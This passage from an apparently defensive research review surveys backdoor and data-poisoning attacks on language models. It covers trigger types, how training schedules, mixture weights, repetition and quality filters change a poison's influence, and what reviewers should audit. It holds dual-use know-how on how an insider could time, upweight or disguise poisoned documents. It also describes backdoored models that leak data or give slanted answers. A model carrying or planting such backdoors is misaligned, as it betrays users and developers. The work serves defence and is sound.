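*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Its scanner gets a model to reproduce pieces of its training data and then looks for likely triggers in the output. The scanner therefore depends on memorisation, which varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) sampled 512 outputs from its own backdoored model, and only one was related to the poison. *Compositional Threat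 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the scanner mainly suits fixed triggers and may miss ones that depend on context.

### Ordinary text

Models can learn both common and rare words as triggers. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In a few of these, a harmful request contained an added word and the response was a single word of agreement. After about 50 such examples, adding the word made some models comply with new harmful requests, whether the word was common or rare. Tan and colleagues conclude that any single word will work, although their set-up lists only three.

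None of the answers in that training data were harmful, so a filter that checks answers would have found nothing. The requests were harmful, but safety training data normally includes harmful requests, so they wouldn't have looked strange.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often ordinary words accidentally set off a backdoor that made an agent leak data through its tools. The backdoor worked in over 94% of triggered tests for every model and subject area. Across 5,000 general requests, a trigger of one ordinary word fired by accident 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the model, and a trigger of two words did so 0.2% to 0.3% of the time. A routine test of 1,000 requests would therefore probably set off either kind at least once, and the unexpected tool call would appear in the logs. However, a two-word trigger would produce only about two or three such calls, and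 reviewers might not investigate so few.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary trigger worked far more often than the rare string, but common triggers may have a disadvantage in pretraining. Extra clean text barely weakened the backdoors described earlier, perhaps because it rarely contained their triggers. Clean text would contain a common trigger more often, so the number of poisoned documents needed might grow with the corpus. The published experiments haven't tested this.

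### Sentence structure and style

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a grammatical pattern as the trigger. They rewrote some training sentences to follow that pattern and gave them all the same label, then trained text classifiers on the altered data. The trigger produced the chosen label in 92% to nearly 100% of tests, depending on the task and the model.

People were very bad at spotting sentences poisoned with a grammatical trigger. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 normal movie-review sentences and asked annotators which ones a machine had altered, with three people judging each sentence. The annotators' F1 score, which is high only if they find most of the poisoned sentences and raise few false alarms, was 9.9 out of 100 for the grammatical trigger, compared with 72.5 for inserted rare words and 86.8 for an inserted sentence.

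Automatic checks did little better. A filter that removes out-of-place words lowered the success rate of the inserted triggers by more than 40 percentage points on average, but that of the grammatical trigger by only about one. Rewriting every sentence into a single common structure cut the grammatical trigger's success rate from over 90% to between 57% and 69%. However, this also lowered the classifiers' accuracy on clean text by 6 to 12 points, and the defender had to know that the trigger was a sentence structure.

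Qi and colleagues also measured the trade-off between how well a trigger blends in and how reliably it works. When the trigger was a sentence structure that already appeared in 32% of the clean training sentences, the attack succeeded 88.9% of the time and the classifier labelled 86.6% of clean sentences correctly. With a structure that appeared in only 0.01%, the figures were 96.9% and 90.4%. The common structure was less effective and did more visible damage to accuracy on clean sentences, which supports the idea that clean text competes with a common trigger.

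These were small classifiers, and the attack poisoned 20% to 30% of their training samples. The study shows that a model can learn an abstract trigger. It does not show that a few hundred documents would teach one to a language model in pretraining.

Writing style can serve as a trigger in a similar way. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier style-based attack that succeeded over 90% of the time and resisted a filter for out-of-place words. For current language models, *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 97% success for one style, at most 2.5% accidental activation, and little detection by perplexity filters. The paper assumes that the attacker supplies the finished model, which gives far more control than adding documents to a corpus.

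A defender is more likely to find style triggers by comparing documents than by reading them one at a time. A few hundred documents that share an unusual style but supposedly come from different sources would stand out as a group. However, large corpora also contain legal archives, religious texts and machine-written data, which have uniform styles for innocent reasons.

### Topics and dates

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 evaluations to compare triggers made of specific tokens with triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. Both kinds could make a model biased about a chosen subject with little loss of general ability. Meaning-based triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, but neither kind worked well for producing positive bias.

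Das and colleagues assumed that the attacker is the company that builds the model and can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as it likes, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what topic triggers can do than to an estimate of what one insider could achieve with a few documents.

A defender can look for a topic trigger by asking matching questions about many people, companies and countries and comparing the answers. An unusual answer doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as expecting a grassy background whenever a picture shows a cow. An attacker might be able to exploit these too. An investigator who finds a trigger in a model still has to check the training data to determine whether somebody planted it.

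Date triggers have mostly appeared in fine-tuning experiments, including the two described earlier in which models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. Testers can easily check for such triggers by repeating prompts with different years. Souly and colleagues also list a trigger that is harder to test for, a discussion of events that happen after the model's release. Before release, testers can only make up plausible headlines, and a model might not treat invented events like real ones.

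### Combinations of conditions

Some backdoors activate only when several conditions are met at once. Das and colleagues describe a design that splits the trigger across different parts of a prompt, so that no piece works alone. *Lethe* describes another that depends on topics from several turns of a conversation. Testing each condition separately would find neither backdoor. The number of combinations grows quickly, since 1,000 topics and 100 kinds of user make 100,000 pairs.

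Haselhorst and colleagues built a backdoor into a 7-billion-parameter model so that it gave slanted political answers only if a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. To search for the backdoor, the team trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two models still differed.

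Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7. For another backdoor, which responded to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter, triggering prompts scored 204 and near misses also scored 3.7. The combined trigger stood out much less, but its near misses were still somewhat visible, which matters because a defender is far more likely to test a near miss than the exact combination.

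The same method was about equally poor at putting the relevant prompts in its top ten for a third-party backdoor with a fixed string, so combinations are not necessarily the hardest triggers to detect. The result does suggest that Reese and colleagues were too pessimistic when they wrote that abstract triggers make traditional detection of backdoors in language models "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Newer methods can provide at least a hint of where to look.

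The training data may also help reveal a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues included near misses with normal responses in theirs, and Lamerton and Roger's precise loyalty depended on such counterexamples. A defender could search for clusters of documents that are nearly alike but show different behaviour, although each document may look harmless on its own and ordinary safety data contains similar contrasts.

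### A trigger that isn't in the data

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although the training data contained neither. Searching a corpus for a trigger can therefore fail even when a model has learned one. They intended the method as a defense, to let the owner of a dataset check whether someone else had trained a model on it.

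They looked for texts that would change a model's weights in much the same way as training on the secret prompt and response would. They tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, which is under 500,000 tokens for the largest model and close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When given the secret prompt, the largest model ranked the tokens of the secret response so high among its predictions that the probability of this happening by chance was below $10^{-55}$. Benchmark scores did not change significantly.

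Someone who discovers a trigger can normally search the corpus for it, find the documents that contain it, and use provenance records to see who added them. With an indirect trigger, this search finds nothing even if the corpus is poisoned.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested the method with secrets made of random tokens and responses of at most ten tokens, so their experiments don't show that it could teach a model a harmful behaviour. Planting the secret pair directly worked better than this method. They also didn't post-train their models, so it's unknown whether the effect would survive post-training.

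The poisoned texts were also garbled, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality. A developer that runs such a classifier over its whole corpus would probably remove them. But the classifier would miss them if an insider added them after the quality filter and nobody checked the final training data again. The method also requires knowledge of the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, which an insider is more likely to have than an outsider.

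## Does data added late in training have more influence?

An insider who can edit the data mixture may be able to choose when a trigger document appears in training, and mid-training looks like the best time. The mid-training mix is small, and developers often give its most valuable sources a high weight. Little training follows, so later text is less likely to overwrite what the model has learned.

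Data added late may not have more influence, because developers usually lower the learning rate during mid-training, and each document then changes the weights less. If the model has almost stopped learning by then, late documents have no advantage over earlier ones.

### Testing a model on its own training data

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured how these two effects balance out for ordinary text. After training a model, they went back through the batches it had trained on, in the original order, and measured how well the finished model predicted each one. They call the result the training re-evaluation curve. If $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $\theta_T$ stands for the final weights after $T$ steps, the curve is

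$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\, \theta_T),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error. The batches all come from the same mixture, so the curve would be flat if the model retained everything equally. A dip marks a stretch of training that the model retained better than the rest.

The team then tested whether the dip is also the best point in training for valuable data. They trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of which came from a code-heavy mix. They divided training into ten equal parts and trained ten models, placing the code-heavy text in a different part for each. They repeated this for three learning-rate schedules. Under every schedule, the model trained on the code-heavy text where the curve was lowest was the best at predicting new text of that kind.

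The best place for the code-heavy text wasn't always the end of training. With a schedule that cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best place was before the cut. With a schedule that lowered the rate linearly to zero, the last tenth was the best of the ten positions, but the curve turned back up in the final steps. Spreading the text evenly through the run worked better than concentrating it at any position except the best one.

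### How much each step contributes

Measuring the curve requires a finished model, so Bergsma and colleagues looked for a way to predict it. Most developers train language models with AdamW, a method that does two things at each step. It adds an update based on the current batch, and it shrinks all the existing weights slightly, which researchers call weight decay. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which the update from step $i$ counts with the coefficient

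$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda).$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$, $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $j$ runs over the steps after $i$. The factor $\eta_i\lambda$ measures how strongly the update enters the weights, and the product measures how much of it remains after weight decay in the later steps. More of a late document's update remains because fewer steps follow it, but the update enters less strongly if the learning rate has already fallen.

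The balance depends on the timescale $\tau = 1/(\eta_{\max}\lambda T)$, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak learning rate. $\tau$ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the model averages its updates while the rate is at its peak. With the settings in the placement test, $\tau$ is about 0.1, and each step at the peak rate shrinks the older weights by about 0.02%. After a tenth of the run at that rate, about 37% of an earlier update remains.

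Suppose the rate falls in a straight line to zero, and ignore the short warm-up at the start in which it first rises. If $x$ is the fraction of training completed, the rate is $\eta_{\max}(1-x)$, and for a long run the coefficient becomes

$$c(x) \propto (1-x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-x)^2}{2\tau}\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-x)^2 = \tau$, so the coefficient peaks at $x = 1 - \sqrt{\tau}$. For $\tau = 0.1$, that is about 68% of the way through training. A shorter timescale of 0.02 moves the peak to 86%, and a longer one of 0.3 moves it to 45%.

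The shape of the schedule matters even more than the timescale. The table shows the formula's results for four schedules, all with $\tau = 0.1$. If every step counted equally, the final tenth of training would have a 10% share.

| Learning-rate schedule | Point where a step contributes most | Share contributed by the final tenth of training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant throughout | The last step | 63% |
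| Constant, then a straight line to zero over the final tenth | 90% | 39% |
| Straight line to zero over the whole run | 68% | 5% |
| Constant, then a cut to 1% of the peak at 70% | 70% | 1% |

The same documents in the same place can thus count for six times their fair share or for a tenth of it.

The formula is incomplete, however. It overstates the effect of early data, because an early update corrects the errors of a model that was very different from the finished one, and part of that correction is out of date by the end. Bergsma and colleagues therefore multiply by a power of the training fraction:

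$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{re}}(x) = 1 - c(x)^{p}\, x^{m}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{re}}$ is the predicted curve, rescaled so that 1 means no special retention. The team fixed $p$ at 0.5 and fitted $m$ to small models. The correction always moves the best-retained point later. With $\tau = 0.1$ and an illustrative $m$ of 5, that point moves from 68% to about 92% of the way through training. This is consistent with the placement test, where the last tenth did best. A fit to models with 111 million parameters also predicted the shape of the curve well for models with up to 3.3 billion.

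These results are for ordinary web text, code and mathematics. The team didn't test trigger documents, and the curve may not apply to them. It measures how well a model predicts one batch, while trigger documents reinforce each other by repeating one unusual association across many batches. Results also vary with how memory is measured. Biderman and colleagues found in 2023 that a passage's position in training had little effect on whether Pythia models could reproduce it word for word. Bergsma and colleagues think exact reproduction is too coarse a measure to show the effect, but it isn't obvious which measure is the better guide to backdoors.

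The dip also became shallower as models trained on more tokens per parameter. Timing may therefore matter less for commercial models, which usually train on more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal models in most experiments. But many large commercial models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token. In the team's small tests of that design, adding experts made the dip deeper.

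### Why the schedule matters so much

Other experiments with ordinary data suggest the same. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, using only 4 million tokens of mathematics. When the mathematics came at the end, a developer who lowered the learning rate throughout training would need about 28 times as much of it to get the same result as one who held the rate high until the last tenth.

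*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares four runs, pairing each of two learning-rate schedules with either more curated data or no change in data during the last tenth of training. The curated data helped when the learning rate stayed constant until that last tenth and then fell. It slightly hurt when the rate had been falling along a cosine curve since early in the run. The developers suspect that the model needs time to adapt to new data and that the cosine schedule left the rate too low for it to do so.

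*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found in over 250 runs that changing only the learning rate schedule could reverse whether it was better to add data early or late. The runs used the same amount of mathematics data but varied how early it entered mid-training. Models trained at a constant learning rate learned mathematics best when all of it came at the very end, while those trained at a rate that fell throughout learned it better when it entered earlier, mixed with web text. Models learned best when the rate began to fall well after the mathematics had entered. In all 19 sets of runs that tested this, the best decline took up only the last 10% to 40% of the period in which the model saw mathematics.

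Developers have good reason to follow that advice. If they do, they will train on most of their mid-training data, including any trigger documents in it, at a high learning rate.

Late data may have less influence for reasons besides the falling learning rate. Liu and colleagues added code to the training of models with 70 and 160 million parameters, starting between 12 billion and 105 billion tokens into a run of 128 billion. Making code 80% of the mix gave the best results when it was added early, but did much worse than 10% when it was added late. The team thinks that models become less adaptable as training proceeds, so a higher share of code can't make up for a late start. But the learning rate had fallen most of the way by 105 billion tokens, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a less adaptable model from that of a low learning rate.

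### Direct evidence from poisoning

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of training stage from that of learning rate for a backdoor. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each on ten batches made up entirely of language-switching poison, using the lowest learning rate from the original run for all three. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, so the last copy was no harder to poison than the first, even though it had seen four times as much clean text.

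This is some evidence against the idea that new behaviour is harder to train into older models, at least for this backdoor. But the test is coarse. A difference that matters for a few hundred scattered documents might not show up when the model is trained on thousands of poisoned samples in a row. When the team trained each copy at the learning rate originally used at that point in training, the copies still needed about the same number of batches, though the results for the earliest copy were noisier.

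The learning rate did have a clear effect in fine-tuning. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned ones to switch language in over 80% of triggered generations at the highest rate tested, and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. The lower rate therefore weakened each poisoned example, but less than proportionally. The Llama model showed the same pattern with the harmful-request backdoor.

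The team also varied the position of the poison in Llama's fine-tuning data. At a constant learning rate, putting it all at the end worked very well with 100 or more poisoned examples. When the learning rate fell linearly, the same placement failed, which the team attributes to the very small rate at the end. Mixing the poison evenly through the data worked under both schedules and was the most effective arrangement overall. This matches what Bergsma and colleagues found for code, where an even spread beat all but the best position.

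Twenty poisoned examples at the end weren't enough, even at a constant rate, and the model needed more of them after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000. The team suspects that the harmless fine-tuning somehow made the backdoor harder to learn. If so, models trained for longer resist backdoors to some degree, contrary to what the test with the three Pythia copies suggested.

Clean training after the poison also matters, because it weakens the effect of early documents. Souly and colleagues poisoned the last of the three Pythia copies with five batches, then trained it on clean data for the rest of its original schedule. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so going from 100 to 1,000 clean batches would lower it only about as much as going from 10 to 100.

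This suggests that early poison loses some of its effect quickly and the rest slowly. But the clean training used the run's lowest learning rate, which probably also slowed the forgetting. In another test, the team started from the halfway copy and planted the backdoor with three different arrangements of poison. All three reached almost 100% success and then declined at different speeds. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the team drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

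None of these tests included a real mid-training stage. Hu and colleagues also trained their agents without one, and they write that "it is unknown whether poison will persist differently in such phases". No later published test appears to have answered the question.

The closest evidence comes from the experiments by Tice and colleagues described earlier, which did not involve a trigger. Text about misbehaving AI sometimes did lasting harm when it was added only late in training. This hints that the effects of late text survive post-training better than those of earlier text, but general misbehaviour may not be a good guide to how a backdoor behaves. A proper test would resemble the one with code. It would place the same trigger documents in different parts of otherwise identical training runs, then apply ordinary post-training.

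### What published recipes do

Mid-training makes up 2% to 20% of total training in the models Liu and colleagues surveyed. The 100-billion-token Olmo 3 mix is at the low end, at under 2% of the pretraining total. Some recipes lower the learning rate during this stage, and others raise it again before lowering it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the second approach for the 6.9-billion-parameter models they built to study data filtering. After the main stage, they "refreshed" the learning rate and trained on a smaller mix with extra instructions and specialised text. The table compares this recipe with two others, using the details of Nemotron-4 that Bergsma and colleagues report.

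| Model | Main stage | Late stage | Learning rate in the late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 500 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens | Raised again |
| Bergsma and colleagues, 3.9 billion | 900 billion | 18 billion | Raised from zero to 1%, 3% or 10% of the earlier peak, then back to zero |
| Nemotron-4, 15 billion | 8 trillion | 300 billion | Continues down from a tenth of the peak |

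Raising the learning rate weakens the objection that late documents arrive when the model has stopped learning, but doesn't remove it, because the rate usually falls again before the end. In the 3.9-billion-parameter model, Bergsma and colleagues placed 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text either partway through the late stage or at its end. The earlier position worked better at all three learning rates, though the differences were small. At the highest rate, the model ended up worse at mathematics than before the late stage began.

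Data added in the last few steps of training may have little influence, as an experiment with Llama 3 suggests. Its developers finished training two models on practice problems for mathematics tests. The 8-billion-parameter model improved a lot, but the 405-billion-parameter model didn't. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model saw this data in its last 40 million tokens, while its learning rate fell from an already tiny value to zero. At 16 million tokens per batch, that is about three steps. According to their formula, those steps have almost no influence, which would explain the result, but they didn't retrain the model to check.

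The learning rate schedule also affects how much the last training documents influence the finished model. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that models overfit strongly to their last training data when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak, but not when it fell to zero. A developer who stops at a tenth of the peak, perhaps to leave room for more training later, therefore gives the last documents more influence.

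### Where should reviewers look?

Late data could give an insider more leverage in three ways, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

The influence of each document is the least certain part of the answer. A document seen in mid-training can have more or less influence than average, depending on the learning rate schedule. If the learning rate decays to zero, documents in the last few steps have almost no influence.

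Late poisoning has a clearer advantage in whether its effect survives to the finished model, because less clean training follows it and the poisoned documents are closer together. Spread over the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, 250 documents would appear about once every 24 billion tokens, compared with about once every 400 million in that model's mid-training mix. The mid-training documents would be packed more densely than in any of Souly and colleagues' successful 250-document runs on their largest model, so the earlier doubt about forgetting between documents is much weaker for mid-training.

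The number of people who handle the mix also matters, for reasons unrelated to how models learn. Published recipes describe what goes into mid-training but generally not who can change it. Fewer people plausibly work on a small mix of chosen datasets than on a web corpus, and each decision affects a larger share of the mix. If one engineer can add a dataset because it raises a test score, a second person might never look at the documents. But a small group with access is also easier to supervise.

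Survival and access are reason enough to review the mid-training mix first, even if its documents turn out to have no special influence. The mix is also small enough to examine far more thoroughly than a pretraining corpus. O'Brien and colleagues screened all their pretraining and mid-training documents for hazardous biology with a word list, then ran a classifier on the ones it flagged. The classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But they knew what subject they were looking for, and a reviewer hunting for an unknown trigger doesn't. Their result therefore shows that scanning the text takes little computing power, but not that recognising the poison would.

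Within a run, reviewers can use the learning-rate schedule to decide which data to check most closely. A developer knows every number in the formula for $c_i$, so it can calculate the curve before training starts. If the rate stays high through most of mid-training, the whole mix deserves close attention. If the rate falls to zero over a long run, data from well before the end may deserve as much attention as data from the final steps. Because the curve is untested on backdoors, it is better suited to ranking documents for extra review than to ruling any out.

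The learning rate schedule therefore needs protection too. An engineer who keeps the rate high for longer changes which documents have the most influence, without touching any data, so a reviewer who approved the data mix under the old schedule should hear about the new one. The reviewer should also hear when someone adds a training stage to a finished model and raises the rate again, because text added in that stage can also shape the model.

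Early data still needs provenance records and some review. The Pythia checkpoint saved a quarter of the way through training was as easy to poison as the final one, and later clean training can make an early backdoor harder to find, as described earlier. Bergsma and colleagues suggest studying whether developers could place undesirable text where the model retains it least. For a pipeline with some poorly vetted sources, that would usually mean using them early. This takes little effort to try, but nobody has shown that it stops a backdoor. A developer who relied on it instead of review would be depending on the model to forget the backdoor, and forgetting in Pythia was slow and uneven.

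## Can mixture weights, repetition and filters be used to poison a model?

Mixture weights and filter thresholds, like the learning-rate schedule, let an engineer change a document's influence without editing any text. They determine whether the model trains on a document and how many times.

A document's exposure count is the number of copies in a source multiplied by the number of passes that training makes over that source. Suppose a collection of gardening manuals contains 10 billion tokens, and the whole run is 1 trillion tokens long. At a weight of 1%, the run includes 10 billion tokens from the collection, or one pass. If an engineer raises the weight to 4%, the run includes 40 billion tokens from the collection, or four passes. This change adds no files and reduces the number of tokens from other sources by only about 3%.

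Some documents appear in several sources, so their exposures add up. For a document $d$, the total is

$$E_d = \sum_s k_{d,s}\,\frac{w_s\,T}{n_s},$$

where $k_{d,s}$ is the number of copies left in source $s$ after filtering, $w_s$ is the source's weight, $n_s$ is the number of tokens left in it, and $T$ is the length of the run. A filter that removes the document sets $k_{d,s}$ to zero. Filtering also shrinks $n_s$, so the model sees the surviving documents more often if the weight stays the same. If a stricter threshold cut the gardening collection to 5 billion tokens, a 4% weight would mean eight passes.

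The number of passes varies widely in real recipes. The table gives averages for the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, calculated from the token counts that Ettinger and colleagues report.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Educational code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
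| Mathematics web pages (FineMath) | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.7 |

On average, the model saw a FineMath document about eight times as often as a general web page. FineMath is a reprocessed selection of Common Crawl pages, so the same page could be in both FineMath and the general web data unless the developer removes the overlap. The mid-training mix also reuses some of the best web pages and PDFs, so the model sees those more times still.

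### Do repeats count like distinct documents?

If showing a model one document four times worked as well as showing it four different documents, 63 trigger documents in the reweighted gardening collection would have the same effect as about 250. No published experiment on language model pretraining seems to have tested this.

The closest test of repetition is in *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which fine-tuned three small models to describe code, using 10,000 samples, five of them poisoned. In two of the models, the average attack success rate, counting one output per input, was below 0.01% for the first three passes over the data and then rose substantially. Repetition can therefore make a backdoor work when a single pass over the same data would not.

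More repetition didn't always make a backdoor more effective. In the third model, one backdoor planted with five poisoned samples worked over 90% of the time after four passes (20 exposures), but only about 25% of the time after ten (50 exposures). The researchers suspect that the model had memorised the samples whole and stopped recognising the trigger in unfamiliar code. With ten poisoned samples, success rates mostly levelled off after the fourth pass.

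*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisoned the pretraining of models that match images with text, and its backdoors took effect within two or three passes over the training data. It didn't compare repeated examples with new ones.

There is some reason to expect repeats to work well, because extra passes spread a document's exposures across separate batches, and Souly and colleagues found that poison spread across batches was more efficient than poison packed into a few. For ordinary data, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over a dataset are as useful as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit declines. But they measured the model's overall performance, which may be a poor guide to how well it learns one rare association.

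Research on memorisation is also indirect evidence, because a model can recite a document without applying its content to a new prompt. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the link between repetition and memorised output as the most widely confirmed result in this field. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), memorisation rises faster than the number of copies, and models rarely memorise text that appears only a few times.

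In a controlled test, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025, *Hubble*) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data up to 256 times each, then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, whereas extra clean text barely weakened the backdoors described earlier. A defender therefore can't use memorisation results to work out how many exposures a backdoor needs.

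The team also compared exact copies with reworded ones. The 8-billion-parameter model was better at recalling personal details from a name alone when its training data contained many reworded versions of a made-up biography than when it contained many exact copies. But models trained on reworded test questions still failed to answer the originals. For one set of reasoning questions, training on more exact copies in multiple-choice form made a model worse at the same questions in fill-in-the-blank form.

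A backdoor usually has to work on prompts that weren't in the training data, so varied documents probably help an attacker more than the same number of exact repeats. Even so, reviewers should assume that raising a source from one pass to four could strengthen any poison in it. The evidence doesn't show that the effect is exactly fourfold, or that it keeps growing after dozens of passes.

### How developers choose the settings

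*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the Olmo 3 mix. Developers train small models on different blends and use the results to predict which blend will score best. For Olmo 3, these trial models had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each, with about five models for every source or topic compared. The team also capped repetition at roughly four to seven passes.

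*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) explains that this approach assumes a blend that works well in a small run will also work well in a large one. Chen and colleagues found that models with at least 15 million parameters ranked blends much as a 1-billion-parameter model did, with a rank correlation above 0.89, compared with 0.73 for 1-million-parameter models. *Decouple Searching from Training* warns that tiny trials become inaccurate for harder skills such as mathematics and coding, and says that many developers use mid-sized models instead.

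Short trials can also mislead because they change the number of passes over each source. In a trial one-sixteenth as long as the full run, a source that should get four passes gets only a quarter of one. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error in *Repetition Mismatch* by mixing a small set of Wikipedia articles with web text. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the estimate of the best share of web text from a short trial was off by 85 percentage points. When they shrank the sources along with the run to keep the number of passes the same, the error fell to 10 points.

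An engineer can therefore have a good reason to change a weight sharply. Repeating a source many times can also be legitimate. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) tested a mix in which the predicted best repetition counts were 35 for a Wikipedia source and 17 for a collection of academic papers. A rise from one pass to four would look modest beside those counts.

Such changes are also frequent. The Olmo developers repeatedly added, removed, split and revised datasets. For mathematics in mid-training alone, Ettinger and colleagues considered 25 sources in 80 short training runs. Developers still set many weights by hand. Tu and colleagues note that the Llama 3 team gave new datasets a 30% weight and its usual mix 70%.

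Developers also experiment with filter thresholds. For the German corpus described in *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) scored translated documents for quality and built three training sets with cut-offs of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The Olmo 3 team divided its web text into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each, then searched for a curve that set how often each tier would appear. An insider's small change to a threshold or curve would look like another experiment.

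As with new mid-training datasets, a harmful change could even come with a better test score. When the Olmo 3 team used tests that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, its method produced blends that favoured those skills. Someone who chooses the tests can therefore influence the mixture weights without editing them.

The trials are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. At FineMath's final weight, a 3-billion-token trial would include about 77 million of FineMath's 34.1 billion tokens, or one in 440. If 250 trigger documents were hidden in FineMath, the trial would contain fewer than one of them on average.

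### Attacks on quality filters

*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the selection of fine-tuning data. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones, filtered them by quality and fine-tuned three chat models on the rest. Openly harmful examples received low quality scores. Only six of 100 remained after a filter removed 30% of the data, and none after it removed 90%.

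The team then rewrote poisoned examples to score well but still weaken the model's safety training. Over 90 of the 100 poisoned examples survived the 90% filter. If that filter kept 200 of the 2,000 examples, the poisoned share rose from 5% to about 45%. An AI judge rated one reply to each of 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The three poisoned models averaged 3.3 to 4.0, compared with about 1.7 for models trained on filtered clean data.

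Strict filtering strengthened the attack on one model, raising its average from 2.55 to 3.30, and hardly changed the results for the other two. The rewritten examples also survived filtering better than other poison under two quality classifiers that the team hadn't used to write them. A developer therefore can't assume that keeping its classifier's details secret would stop such an attack.

This attack had no trigger and weakened the model's safety in general. Adding clean examples reduced its effect, unlike in most of the backdoor experiments described earlier. The result shows that poison can pass a quality filter and still cause harm, but not how many poisoned documents it would take to create a backdoor in pretraining.

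No one seems to have published a comparable attack on data selection for language model pretraining, or an experiment in which an insider changes the mixture weights or filter thresholds. Graf and colleagues say it is still unclear how far an attacker could exploit the published details of an open pipeline. Bouaziz and colleagues used garbled poison texts that were easy to filter out, but they think later work could make such texts less conspicuous.

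Disguising a poisoned document as high-quality text could help an attacker more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Under the Olmo 3 approach, a document with a high quality score can both pass the filter and be repeated so that the model sees it up to seven times.

### What should reviewers record and compare?

The exposure formula shows which settings a developer needs to keep. The weight alone isn't enough, since a 4% weight could mean one pass over a large source or 40 passes over a small one.

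| Setting | What to record | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | Weight, size after filtering and number of passes, for every training stage | How often the model sees each document |
| Quality filter | Classifier version, its training examples and all thresholds | Whether a new version admits different documents |
| Upsampling | Planned repeats for each source and quality tier | Whether the repeats in the final data match the plan |
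| Deduplication | Method, similarity threshold, sources compared and place in the pipeline | Where copies could enter afterwards |
| Reasons for the weights | Trial results, test suite and manual changes | Whether the calculation really gives those weights |

Zhou and colleagues recommend treating repetition as an explicit setting because this improves predictions about data mixes. An explicit setting would also help security reviewers notice an unexplained rise in the number of passes over the data. A later section covers whether someone other than the engineer has to approve such a rise.

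Reviewers can then compare the training data before and after a change. The comparison has to include the number of exposures per document, because raising a source from one pass to four leaves the list of documents unchanged. With these counts, reviewers would see that every gardening manual went from one exposure to four, and that documents from other sources had slightly fewer.

Changing a threshold alters the document list, but often by more documents than anyone could read. The Olmo 3 web pool had 9.7 billion documents in 480 groups, or about 20 million per group on average. If lowering a threshold admitted one group of that size containing 250 trigger documents, a random sample of 1,000 new documents would have only about a 1% chance of including a trigger document.

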